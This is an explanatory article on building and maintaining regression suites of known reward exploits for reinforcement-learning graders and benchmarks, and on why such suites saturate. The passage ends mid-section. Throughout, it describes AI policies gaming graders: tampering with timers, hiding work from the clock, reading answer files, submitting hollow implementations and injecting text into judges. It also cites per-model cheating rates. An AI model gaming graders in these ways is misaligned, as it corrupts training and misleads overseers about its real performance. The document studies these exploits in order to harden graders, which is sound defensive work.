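# Regression suites of known reward exploits and how they saturate

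## What is a regression suite of reward exploits?

A regression suite of reward exploits is a collection of tricks that have earned AI systems reward they did not deserve. Engineers rerun these tricks against each new version of the program that gives out reward. The idea comes from software engineering, where teams rerun tests for old bugs whenever they change the code. In AI, it applies to reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and shifts towards whatever scored well. It applies equally to benchmarks, which score finished models in much the same way.

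The policy is the model being trained or tested. A submission is what the policy produces, which may be an answer, a program, or the state of a computer after the policy has used it. The grader determines how much reward the submission gets. It may be a script that compares an answer with a key, a set of tests that run a program, or another language model that scores the work. Researchers often call graders verifiers, and they call a language model used as a grader a judge. A reward exploit is a submission or action that earns reward without doing the intended task.

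### From submission to reward

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader error, describe the usual training loop. For each task the policy writes a group of submissions, say eight, and the grader gives each a 1 or a 0. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares every reward with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

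Training makes submissions with a positive advantage more likely and submissions with a negative one less likely. The formula doesn't refer to the task, so an exploit that the grader accepts counts the same as an honest solution.

An exploit can get a larger advantage than an honest solution. Suppose four of the eight submissions solve the task honestly and the other four fail. Each honest solution has an advantage of 1. If the task is so hard that all seven honest attempts fail and only an exploit passes, the exploit's advantage is about 2.6, and each honest failure gets about −0.4. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Kevin*, when they trained small models to write programs for graphics chips. The models could rarely write a correct program, so programs that copied or called the reference solution were likely the only ones to earn any reward, and training reinforced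 them disproportionately. The first remedy was to start from a more capable model, though it also produced some exploits.

### A clock that the submission can reach

Graphics-chip programs, known as kernels, supply the clearest example of an exploit. KernelBench, a public benchmark, gives a model a working reference program and asks for a faster one. The grader checks that the new kernel produces the right output, then times it. The reward is a ratio:

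speedup = reference running time ÷ submission's running time

A kernel that halves the running time scores 2, but the score also rises if the clock reads low. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that gets its time from an ordinary function inside the same running program as the submission. The submission can therefore interfere with the clock and make the grader report an enormous speedup for an unoptimised kernel.

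A related exploit arose unprompted in real training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, rewarded a model for measured speed on KernelBench and found that 82 of the 250 programs it produced had moved work to a place on the chip where the timer did not measure it. The measured speedup was 18-fold, although the programs ran no faster.

Both exploits concern timing, but one tampers with the clock while the other hides work from a clock that is running correctly, so a check that the clock is intact will catch only the first. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a kernel benchmark from the chipmaker NVIDIA, puts them in separate families. It adds another family in which a program stores a result during one run and returns it in the timed run without recomputing it. The benchmark's checks flagged 14.5% of agents' submissions for exploits of any kind. An exploit class is a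 group of exploits that use the same underlying weakness, and the number of classes depends on how finely one describes the weakness.

### Two ways for a grader to be wrong

The grader acts as a classifier that sorts submissions into acceptable and unacceptable. It makes a false positive when it accepts an exploit or a plain mistake, and a false negative when it rejects honest work.

Graders differ in which way they lean. On a standard set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model grading the same set rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. If errors strike at random, a simple quantity summarises their effect on training:

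J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

The gap in average reward between right and wrong submissions shrinks to J times its original size. J is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and about 0.50 for the language model. At J = 0 the reward carries no information about correctness, and below zero the policy learns to favor wrong submissions.

J can be badly misleading about exploits, however, because they are not random errors. In one experiment in the survey, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a model still improved from about 5% to 72% on the mathematics set, compared with 76% with clean rewards. A model from another family did collapse, at 30%. In a separate experiment on arithmetic tasks, researchers planted a single false positive that a certain keyword would trigger. The policy found the keyword and solved only 0.6% of tasks at the first attempt,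 compared with 85.6% after clean training. Another planted error, which fired only half the time, did no such damage because the policy never learned to exploit it.

A grader's average error rate on ordinary submissions is a poor guide to how well it will work in training. A grader can correctly grade nearly everything the policy writes at first and still have one consistent weakness that the policy learns to exploit. This seems to be the best argument for keeping a list of specific exploits alongside any overall measure of accuracy.

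### From regression test to suite

Programmers rerun software regression tests after each change to check that what worked before still works. They write many of these tests after fixing a bug, recording the input that revealed it and the output the program should give. If a later change brings the bug back, the matching test fails.

The same procedure carries over to graders. Each time somebody finds an exploit, they store it as an entry: the task, the exploit, and the verdict a sound grader should give, which is rejection. Beside the exploits they store honest controls, legitimate solutions that the grader must still accept. When the grader changes, or a new one replaces it, they replay the whole collection, running every stored submission unchanged. They then report two numbers, the share of exploits accepted and the share of honest controls accepted. A sound grader would score 0% and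 100%. (Making an entry trustworthy takes more care than this outline suggests.)

Such a library is useful because exploits recur. Zhong and colleagues told three leading models to look for shortcuts in 1,968 computer tasks from five benchmarks, without showing them the graders' code. The models found shortcuts in 323 tasks (16%). Similar patterns, such as reading the answer from an unguarded file, appeared across tasks and benchmarks. Some tasks had several unrelated weaknesses, so fixing one left the others open.

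The same study shows why one number is not enough. The researchers set up a loop, which they call hardening, in which one model attacks a grader and another repairs it. To track progress on KernelBench, they gathered 15 exploit strategies from public reports and had a model attempt each about nine times, producing 133 stored attacks. They also collected 49 honest solutions and scored the same attacks and solutions against successive versions of the grader.

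| Version of the grader | Stored attacks accepted | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 98% |
| After eight rounds of the loop | 0% | 0% |
| The same, with over-strict defences relaxed | 0% | 98% |

The two repaired graders do equally well against the attacks, but one is useless because it rejects everything, and GRPO can't learn from a group of submissions that all score zero. The repairs had blocked the ordinary way of submitting a custom kernel. Nobody noticed during the loop because the one reference solution used for checking did not work that way. The 62% attack success rate against the original grader reflects the attacking model's skill as well as the grader's weakness, since the other 38% of the attacks failed even before any repair. A suite that stored only attacks known to have worked would have started at 100%.

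Honest controls matter for the clock example too. Li and colleagues responded to hidden work by making the clock wait for all of a program's parallel activity to finish. Lin and colleagues forbid that kind of parallel activity, and they acknowledge that the ban restricts some honest kernels but consider that acceptable. A suite made up only of exploits could not detect this difference, so it also needs an honest control that uses parallel activity legitimately.

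A database of known exploits can be part of the grader rather than a regression suite. Li and colleagues used theirs this way. When a program's reward jumped suspiciously, a checking model received the three most similar cases from the database before making its judgment. Replaying the database's cases against this grader would be a rather weak test, since the checking model would receive an example nearly identical to the one being tested.

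Replay is only one way to attack a grader. In a hinted attack, a model is told about a known exploit and tries it against the current grader, so it can adapt the exploit to whatever has changed. In a fresh attack, the model searches for an exploit without a hint. If the attacking model can read the grader's source code, the attack is verifier-aware. Researchers report the result as an attack success rate, which depends on whether they count attacks or tasks. When Zhong and colleagues ran three fresh attacks on each of 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, 39% of the attacks beat the original graders, but 56% of the tasks had at least one successful attack.

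### Testing graders and measuring models

Several benchmarks with similar names instead measure how often a model cheats without being told to. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) puts coding agents in a workspace where they can read and edit the tests, and counts how many exploit this. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, as of December 2026, lists 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. These benchmarks compare models on a fixed set of tasks, whereas a regression suite compares graders on a fixed set of exploits. A low cheating rate in today's models does not show that a grader is sound, because a model can leave a loophole unused. A low average is also weak evidence about any particular grader. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the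 evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks, but in every run on one task from another set. The models that cheated least in Thaman's benchmark cheated more on harder variants, and Gabor and colleagues could not rule out that cheating had merely moved to harder problems.

### Saturation

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. It applies to reward, which measures useful work, because the policy is trained to maximize it. It also applies to the suite's score, which measures the grader, if the engineers who repair the grader start working towards that score.

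A suite is saturated when new graders pass nearly all of it, so it can no longer be used to distinguish between them. This can happen because engineers really have fixed the known weaknesses. In the KernelBench study, the share of stored attacks that graders accepted reached 0% at round 8 and stayed there through round 13, the last version measured. The attacking model in the loop was still finding new exploits during those rounds, so the later graders differed in important ways despite their identical scores on the stored attacks. The researchers had also collected attacks that stronger models made without hints, and the acceptance rate for these fell to 0% as well. However, these were also stored submissions, which no attacker had revised to suit the later graders.

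The success of a revised attack depends a good deal on what the attacker can read. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that a KernelBench grader that suppressed attacks by models without access to its code failed in 74% to 97% of trials against models with access.

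## What do software testing and security show about fixed sets of known faults?

Programmers reran tests for old bugs and security engineers catalogued old flaws long before anyone trained a model against a grader. Their experience gives some idea of what a fixed set of known faults can and cannot do. The best evidence comes from an experiment on very small programs and from counts of real attacks, so it may not apply to graders.

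### The pesticide paradox

The central problem is usually called the pesticide paradox, a name Beizer (1990) gave it in *Software Testing Techniques*. Any method of finding bugs leaves behind "a residue of subtler bugs" that it cannot find. Suppose a program has 100 bugs and a set of tests can detect 60 of them. Once programmers have fixed those 60, the program is much better, but the tests detect none of the remaining 40.

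Beizer also observed that programmers learn from the bugs that tests find and change their habits, so they make fewer mistakes of those kinds. Better feedback therefore makes the tests lose effectiveness faster. He advised teams to keep statistics on their bugs, sorted into a sensible taxonomy, because without them a team cannot know how much effectiveness its tests have lost. Engineers who build graders learn from a suite of stored reward exploits in the same way, so their new graders pass more of it and the suite saturates.

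A test that no longer finds new bugs can still be worth running. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus of an international body that certifies software testers, includes the principle that tests wear out but makes an exception for automated regression tests, which can be beneficial to repeat. A test that has passed 500 times in a row is unlikely to find a new bug, but it should still fail if somebody undoes the fix for an old one.

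Neither Beizer's principle nor the exception comes with a measurement of how often a regression test catches a real fault that has returned. Some relevant cases from security are less reassuring than one might expect. There is also good experimental evidence about what happens when a program, rather than a programmer, adapts to a fixed set of tests.

### Repairs that fit only the tests

An automatic repair tool starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. It generates many candidate patches and keeps one that makes all the tests pass. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) examined how well such patches do on tests the tool never used.

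The researchers collected 998 faulty versions of six short programs from students in an introductory programming course. The instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. Each program had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's specification, and the researchers generated the other, mostly by machine, to exercise every branch of a correct solution. In the main experiment, two repair tools worked on 778 faulty versions using the instructor's tests. The researchers gave the tools a quarter, half, three quarters or all of those tests, and made 20 attempts in each case. Each tool patched between 57% and 60% of the versions.

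Every patch passed all the tests its tool was given, because the tools discarded any that didn't. The median patch from either tool passed only 75% of the held-out tests. If a program had passed most of its tests before the repair, the patch was more likely to break something else than to improve the program. A patch that passes the tests used to select it but fails others is an example of what machine-learning researchers call overfitting.

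One assignment was to write a program that returns the median of three numbers. A student's nearly correct program failed one of six machine-generated tests, and a repair tool used those tests to produce a patch that passed all six. But the patched program passed only five of the instructor's seven tests, down from six before the repair. Many of the machine-generated tests contained repeated numbers, which a program with faulty logic can easily get right.

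The repair tools could only delete code or copy it from elsewhere in the same program. Searching for any change that passed a fixed set of tests was enough to produce overfitting, without any understanding of the assignment or intent to cheat. The students overfitted too, and their repairs did not do significantly better on the held-out tests than the tools' repairs.

Giving the tools more of the instructor's tests improved the patches, and patches built from the instructor's tests generalised much better than patches built from machine-generated ones. Trimming unnecessary changes from a patch did not help, and combining several patches by majority vote made little difference. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) similarly reports that, on 224 bugs from a standard collection, adding machine-generated tests often changed the patch a tool produced but was not effective at turning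 incorrect patches into correct ones. The number of tests seems to matter less than whether they express what the program is supposed to do.

The 75% figure comes from tiny student programs and two old tools, and there is no reason to expect the same number for graders. The experiment's design applies to graders much better. A model that repairs a grader until it rejects every stored exploit is doing the same kind of search as those tools, so the stored exploits can't also serve as independent evidence that the repair is good.

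### One flaw and a class of flaws

Security engineers distinguish an individual flaw from the kind of mistake behind it. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, or CVE, gives each publicly recorded flaw its own identifier. The Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, is a taxonomy of mistakes. Its classes include "use after free", in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it, and the out-of-bounds read, in which a program reads past the end of the memory it should be reading.

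A CVE corresponds roughly to an entry in a suite of reward exploits, and a CWE to an exploit class. Engineers can fix a CVE completely, but they can't eliminate a CWE, because someone may make the same kind of mistake in new code.

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 209 publicly disclosed memory flaws by CWE. Out-of-bounds reads made up 113 of them, and the three largest classes together made up 163. An overall score on a collection like this mostly reflects its most common classes. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex repaired 175 of the 209 flaws (84%), including 29 of the 30 in which a program wrote outside its proper memory but only 14 of the 20 use-after-free flaws. Beizer's advice about a taxonomy applies here because a single pass rate would conceal that difference.

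### How often attackers return to old flaws

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the vendor has released a fix. Over several years, Project Zero, a security research team at Google, reviewed the zero-days that defenders had caught in real attacks and counted how many were variants, or close relatives, of flaws that were already public.

Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, counted 6 variants among that year's 24 zero-days. Stone (2022) counted at least 9 variants of flaws that vendors had already patched among the 18 zero-days from the first half of 2022. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) counted 17 variants among 41 zero-days for all of 2022, and 8 of those 17 were variants of zero-days that attackers had used in the previous two years.

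These figures cover only detected attacks, and a defender who has studied a flaw may more easily spot variants of it. Google lists better detection among the possible reasons for the rise from 25% to 41%, along with less thorough patching and attackers using variants more often. The rise is therefore weak evidence that patches got worse. Still, many attackers with the resources to use a zero-day did not need a new kind of flaw. Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, attributes this to attackers taking the path of least resistance.

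Between December 2018 and January 2020, defenders caught attackers using four flaws in Internet Explorer's old JavaScript engine. In each case the engine failed to track a variable and could release its memory too early. Google attributed all four attacks to the same group, which exploited each flaw in the same way. The code needed to trigger some of the flaws differed by only a line or two. In April 2020 Microsoft patched a fifth flaw of the same type.

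Project Zero says a complete patch must be correct, meaning it stops every exploitation of the flaw, and comprehensive, meaning it applies the fix everywhere the flaw occurs. Stone found that vendors often blocked only the route shown in the reported exploit and left the underlying mistake in place. The original fix for one iPhone flaw checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small.

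The pattern has continued since those counts. In July 2025, attackers bypassed fixes that Microsoft had just released for its SharePoint document servers, according to Computing's *Microsoft issues emergency patches for SharePoint zero-day vulnerabilities*. Microsoft said the original update had only "partially addressed" the flaws.

### What a regression test would have caught

Stone concluded that "more comprehensive patching and regression tests" could have prevented at least half of the zero-days in early 2022. Her evidence supports the claim about patching better than the claim about regression tests.

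Replaying an old exploit is useful when a patch never worked. For one of the Internet Explorer flaws, the exploit that prompted Microsoft's 2019 patch still ran after the patch was applied. Replay should also help when someone later undoes a working fix, but Google's list marks only two of the 17 variants from 2022 as undone fixes. In several others, attackers reached the old mistake by a new route, so the unchanged old exploit would have failed even though the patched software was still vulnerable.

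One of the two undone fixes was in Apple's Safari browser, and Stone (2022) reconstructed its history. In 2013 developers fixed a use-after-free flaw by closing all the routes to it, including some that the original report had not mentioned, and added a test with the fix. In 2016 two large code cleanups, which changed 40 and 95 files, removed part of the protection. The flaw stayed open for about five years, until Apple patched it again in January 2022 as a zero-day.

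Stone ran the stored test against the vulnerable version and expected a crash, but the test passed even though the flaw was back. The test approached the flaw by one route, and the tidying had reopened another. The developers had also added a general defence in 2013 that blocked the technique the test relied on.

This is only one case, so it doesn't show how often regression tests fail in this way, but it does show a specific hazard for a suite of reward exploits. The 2013 fix covered several routes while the test covered one, so the test could not protect the whole fix. A stored exploit can also stop working because of an unrelated change, and its failure then looks like a successful defence.

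Broader defences have a better record than individual patches. Browser makers have added protections that make whole classes of flaws harder to exploit, and the number of detected browser zero-days fell from 26 in 2021 to 15 in 2022. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Look What You Made Us Patch* that browsers made up less than 10% of the 90 zero-days detected in 2025. They think this suggests that the protections work, but also that attackers have become better at hiding. Attackers still had other targets, and operating systems accounted for 44% of the total. Memory-safety flaws, which include the Safari and Internet Explorer flaws, still made up about 35%.

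### Attackers who can read the repair

Project Zero had to infer attackers' behaviour from the attacks that defenders caught, but Heldt and colleagues observed it directly by having AI models attack and defend the same software. They used five private environments, most of them based on flaws they had investigated themselves. In the relevant rounds, the defender moved first, and the attacker then responded after being given access to the defender's patch and, where one was available, the original exploit. Changes to the software carried over from one round to the next.

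The defender changed the source code in 117 of these rounds, and the attacker won 115 of them. This result is hard to interpret because the attacker also won if the patch prevented the program from building or broke one of its legitimate functions, so some of the 115 wins may not have involved a successful attack. The rounds also aren't independent. They come from continuing sessions between the same models, and a single defender that never found the right repair could lose many times.

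The researchers examined the patch's status in only five rounds. In one of them, a test confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked, but the attacker then read the patch and found another way to succeed. A visible repair can therefore pass its own test and still fail against an attacker who studies it, though these rounds don't show how often this happens.

Another measurement from the same study comes closer to answering that. The researchers looked at periods when the defender's software did not change, the original exploit had failed and they had tried at least one other exploit. Another exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 such periods, or 18%. These periods are not independent either, some captured half-finished repairs, and the rate depends on which other exploits the researchers happened to try. Even so, replaying only the original exploit would have given the wrong impression in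 all 92.

Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, shows a similar gap. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the most successful attack on each defence succeeded, on average, 15.8 percentage points more often when attackers could revise their attempts than when the attacks were fixed. However, they tested the revised attacks on 40 especially vulnerable cases and the fixed ones on 420.

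### How far the analogy goes

The analogy with graders is strongest for recurrence. Old faults come back when a fix was incomplete or a later change removed it. Classes of fault recur even more readily, sometimes in products from different companies. For example, Apple and Microsoft both built font software on code they had copied from Adobe more than 20 years earlier. A researcher reported a flaw in Microsoft's version in 2014, and in 2020 attackers exploited a very similar flaw in Apple's. Graders that share code or a design probably share weaknesses, so when an exploit is found in one, it is worth running against the others, and a library of exploits makes that easy.

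Reward exploits differ from ordinary software bugs in what happens after a fix. Unlike a programmer, whose next mistake may resemble the last one but is not a response to the patch, a policy under training responds to the grader. If engineers block one exploit, it stops earning reward, and training will reinforce any other exploit that the policy produces and the grader still accepts. Beizer's pesticide metaphor arguably suits this situation better than the software testing he coined it for. Insects become resistant to a pesticide because the survivors breed, and training likewise makes the submissions that get past the grader more common.

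Security is therefore the closer comparison, since human attackers also look for ways around a fix. The comparison is inexact because a policy, like the repair tools that Smith and colleagues studied, needs no intention to attack. A policy can also make an enormous number of attempts and receive a score for each, whereas a human attacker may risk discovery with every attempt.

In other respects a policy is weaker than a determined attacker. It usually can't read the grader's code, whereas the attackers in the 117 rounds could read each patch. Training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy sometimes produces it, and the exploit may also have to work reliably, as the planted errors in Gupta and Joshi's survey suggest. A grader that a determined attacker would quickly defeat may therefore hold up through a training run, at least until a more capable policy produces exploits that the earlier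 one never tried.

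## How is an exploit turned into a test that can be trusted?

The stored test for the Safari flaw passed on a vulnerable browser, so a regression test can mislead engineers even when the original bug was real. With reward exploits, a supposed exploit sometimes also turns out to be a correct solution. A suite that stores it as an exploit will mark down graders that correctly accept it, and engineers who change their grader to pass the suite will make the grader worse. Whoever builds an entry has to choose what to store and then check that it is labeled correctly.

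### Four forms of entry

The simplest entry is a frozen submission, the exact program or set of files that once earned undeserved reward. Zhong and colleagues stored attacks of this kind for KernelBench. Replaying one requires no model and very little compute. Because the submission never changes, any change in the verdict must come from the grader or the environment it runs in. Someone still has to decide what counts as success. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the grader reported a speedup of at least 12-fold. A few submissions with speedups between 10-fold and 12-fold had only used less precise arithmetic, which is arguably legitimate.

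A frozen submission covers only one way of carrying out an exploit. An entry can instead describe the strategy, which a model then carries out anew in a hinted attack. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* used eight descriptions for command-line tasks and seven for KernelBench. Each command-line description explains how the exploit works and which of the grader's assumptions it breaks, and gives an example and possible defences. The attacking model received the whole list at once and had to build a working exploit for its task without seeing the grader's code.

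One description of an exploit can be used for many tasks, and it still works if a file moves. But every attempt requires a model run, and the result depends on the model. Given Zhong and colleagues' hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded against the original KernelBench grader in 62% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in 44%. The attacking model may also solve the task instead of exploiting the grader. On Terminal Bench, a judge classified 10% of the attacks that earned reward as legitimate solutions.

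With both of these forms, somebody must work out afterwards whether the submission cheated. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoid this by planting the loophole themselves. They took a collection of text games, including Wordle and Battleship, and gave the player access to a mock file system. For each planted loophole, the designer writes a function of what the player has seen and what it does next:

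h(observation, action) = 1 if the action uses the loophole, and 0 otherwise

A program evaluates the function at every step, so detection needs no judge. The researchers hid a solution file in 13 games and exposed buggy source code in five. In eight two-player games, the player could read the opponent's instructions or insert text into them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) extends the method to 89 command-line tasks with two loopholes: a hidden solution and readable tests.

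Detection is certain only for the loopholes the designers planted, so a player who finds another shortcut goes unnoticed. The function for the hidden solution also checks for access rather than reward, so opening the file counts as a hack even if the player ignores its contents and loses the game. That definition is reasonable for measuring models, which is what the researchers designed these environments to do. To turn a flagged run into a test for graders, a team would also need to check that the run earned reward and that the reward depended on the loophole.

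*Djinn* (2025), from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, is closer to a test of graders. It is a library of 741 programming problems covering 26 types of exploit. Each problem has a correct solution, an exploit and two graders, one deliberately vulnerable and one meant to be secure. A problem enters the library only if both graders accept the correct solution and only the vulnerable one accepts the exploit. A further check runs exploits of other types against the vulnerable grader, which should accept only the type it was built for.

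The vulnerable grader is a positive control, which shows that the exploit still works when the weakness is present. Developers running the Safari test had no such control. If both graders reject an exploit, the exploit has probably broken, and its failure against a new grader isn't evidence that the new grader is secure. Setting up this control takes a lot of work. Between 30% and 70% of attempts to convert an existing problem succeed, and every new type of exploit needs a vulnerable grader and a first example built by hand.

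Comparing the results of two graders can still mislabel a program. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI measured cheating during training runs as the reward from the vulnerable grader minus the reward from the secure one. It found that many of the apparent exploits were genuine attempts with bugs, which the vulnerable grader accepted because it ran too few tests. A suite could reasonably include these programs, since a sound grader should reject them too, but it would need to label them as cases of insufficient testing rather than as the exploit that the problem was meant to contain.

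The fourth form of entry starts from a correct answer and alters it. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which an AI assistant operates a simulated smartphone. The grader compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a correct sequence that a person wrote. It requires exact matches for items such as an email's identifier and uses a language model to compare wording. To test the grader, the researchers altered correct sequences, knowing which changes would keep them correct and which would make them wrong, then checked its verdicts. The altered sequences therefore need no separate labeling, and those that remain correct serve as honest controls.

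Froger and colleagues acknowledge that such tests "only catch anticipated behaviors" and may not resemble anything an agent would do. In their own training runs, for example, a policy learned to fill its final message with increasingly complicated text resembling code, which led the language model to accept a message with no meaningful answer. The exploit stopped working after they added a check on message style. They also tested the grader on 450 runs that people had labelled. Of the runs it accepted, 99% deserved acceptance, compared with 53% for a language model grading alone. This is weak evidence that the grader resists exploits, because the runs came from agents attempting the tasks rather than from a policy trained against the grader.

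Altered answers can still find weaknesses that attackers miss. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) produced 780 wrong outputs for 40 scientific tasks by rescaling correct outputs, adding noise, shuffling rows or deleting values. The graders for 35 tasks rejected everything that was clearly wrong. Four accepted outputs that were wrong by more than the task's stated precision. The remaining grader checked only each table's row count and smallest value, so it accepted a table with some answers missing. An AI agent had been given an hour to attack each task. It finished its attacks on four of the five weak graders, and all four attacks failed. The agent was looking for ways to avoid the work, whereas the altered outputs tested how carefully each grader checked the result. Altered outputs would therefore not reveal a clock that a submission can tamper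 with.

### Terminal Wrench

A team starting a suite can reuse exploits that others have found. The largest public collection is the *Terminal Wrench* dataset by Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026). They took 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks, added to each a request to look for shortcuts, and ran more than 40,000 trials. A judge found at least one exploit in 395 tasks. The researchers attacked those tasks again, more thoroughly, and kept 331 after automated classification and some manual checks.

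In the second round, three models made 6,289 attempts. Of these, 3,632 earned reward through an exploit, 1,216 earned it by solving the task properly, and 1,441 earned nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 1,027 of the proper solutions, in more than 40% of its attempts, despite instructions to cheat. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only 38. Storing every rewarded attempt as an exploit would have mislabelled a quarter of them, and the error would have been far worse for Claude Opus 4.6 than for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

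*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes how the dataset stores these runs. Each task has up to four folders:

- exploits, with the agent's reasoning intact
- the same exploits after a model has removed the request to cheat and all explicit mentions of cheating
- attacks that failed or turned out to be honest solutions
- successful runs by agents that nobody had asked to cheat

The last folder holds 2,352 runs across the dataset, which can serve as honest controls.

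The second folder matters if the grader is a language model that reads the whole run. In the original version, an agent may openly discuss how to fool the tests, which makes the exploit too easy to detect. Bercovich and colleagues set a judge's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. The judge then caught 82% of the original exploits, 62% of the rewritten ones, and 44% when the researchers left only the agent's actions and their results. The exploits were the same each time, so how a suite stores them can nearly halve the share a judge catches.

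A team also has to make a recorded run replayable. The grader examines the state the agent left the computer in, so somebody has to rebuild that state by repeating the agent's actions. Rajan did this for 147 public leaderboard runs that had passed their graders, and 142 passed again. If the other five had been stored exploits, their failures would have looked like successful defences.

### Why the number of exploitable tasks kept changing

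Three papers from overlapping groups of researchers give three totals for what appears to be the same set of 3,632 exploits.

| Publication | Exploitable tasks | Tasks examined | Exploitable in Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues, April 2026 | 331 | 1,860 | 14 of 89 |
| Zhong and colleagues, June 2026 | 323 | 1,968 | 13 of 89 |
| *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, October 2026 | 409 | 1,860 | 47 of 89 |

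Duplicates explain the change in the number of tasks examined. The five benchmarks list 1,968 tasks in total, but one pair of benchmarks shares 88 tasks and another shares 20. Removing these 108 repeats leaves 1,860. Bercovich and colleagues found 348 exploitable tasks with the repeats and 331 without. Zhong and colleagues' 16% seems to come from dividing a count without repeats by a total that includes them. The small drop from 331 to 323 probably reflects further cleaning.

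The October paper does not explain the rise to 409. The number of exploitable tasks from SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks, stayed at 238 between June and October. All of the increase came from the other benchmarks, where the count rose from 85 to 171. New attacks are an unlikely cause because the number of exploits did not change. The researchers presumably changed how they matched exploits to tasks that appear in several benchmarks.

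This affects any percentage based on the exploits, but not the exploits themselves. A suite that reports results per task needs a permanent identifier for each task and a rule for handling copies. Otherwise, its score can move by about a quarter even when no grader has changed.

The manual checking behind these totals was also limited. People reviewed the first 49 environments in which the judge had confirmed an exploit and found no mistakes. Even in a random sample of 49, finding no mistakes would be compatible with an error rate of about 6%, or some 25 of the 409 tasks. These 49 were not chosen at random, so the true rate could be higher.

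### Classes of weakness

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, reviewed past incidents and sorted the weaknesses behind them into eight classes. They then built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to inspect a benchmark. The agent maps where the grader handles material that the tested model controls, scans for the eight classes, and then writes an exploit to prove that the weaknesses are real.

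| Class | Weakness |
|---|---|
| V1. Isolation failure | The policy and the grader share an environment, so the policy's changes can affect the grading |
| V2. Answers shipped with the test | The policy can reach the reference answer |
| V3. Remote code execution | The grader runs or interprets data that the policy controls |
| V4. Prompt injection | Text in a submission can sway a language model that acts as judge |
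| V5. Weak string matching | The grader looks for words or patterns that a wrong answer can contain |
| V6. Evaluation logic gaps | The grader checks something easier than the task |
| V7. Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on a result, such as a test report, that the policy can alter |
| V8. Excessive permissions | The policy has powers it doesn't need, such as administrator rights or open internet access |

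The KernelBench clock is an example of V1 because it runs inside the same program as the submission, which can tamper with it. The boundaries between classes are not sharp. V7 generalises V3, and a single exploit may use several classes in sequence.

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. It produced a working exploit for each benchmark, and nine of these exploits achieved nearly perfect scores without solving a single task. The flaws differ greatly in importance, so the total is less informative than it looks. Internet access, for example, becomes serious only when the answers are online. By contrast, one flaw in SWE-bench, a benchmark of software bugs, let a nine-line file rewrite the reported result of every test. Storing a copy of that exploit for each of the benchmark's tasks would add hundreds of entries to a suite, but they would all test the same weakness.

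Classes are more useful than counts for deciding what a suite lacks. A suite with 200 entries in V1 and none in V4 provides no evidence about a judge's resistance to prompt injection, whatever its overall score. Classes also apply to graders that nobody has attacked yet. Wang and colleagues turned theirs into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. Six groups of questions cover isolation, input handling, judges, scoring, evaluation logic and permissions, and a seventh covers trial attacks before release. A simple search of the code can answer some of these questions, such as whether the grader executes text from a submission. It can't reliably find V4 or V6 flaws, because those depend on what the task was supposed to require.

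Terminal Wrench sorts exploits into its own 11 categories by what the attacker did. The most common is the hollow implementation, a program that passes the tests without doing the real work, which appears in 2,243 of the 3,632 exploits. Fabricated output appears in 1,071, and some exploits belong to several categories. An attacker can fabricate output because the answer was in a readable file (V2), because the grader only looked for a keyword (V5) or because the tests were too narrow (V6), and each weakness needs a different repair. A suite of grader tests is therefore better organised by weakness than by behaviour, though both are worth recording.

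### When the exploit is the correct fix

Rajan's audit, last updated in November 2026, is the most careful study of whether such labels are right. It uses SWE-bench Verified, in which a model writes a patch for a real bug from a report and the grader runs the project's tests. Each task comes with a reference fix. Rajan took the first 50 tasks, all from two Python projects, and dropped one because its reference fix failed in the test setup. A model then tried to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the bug.

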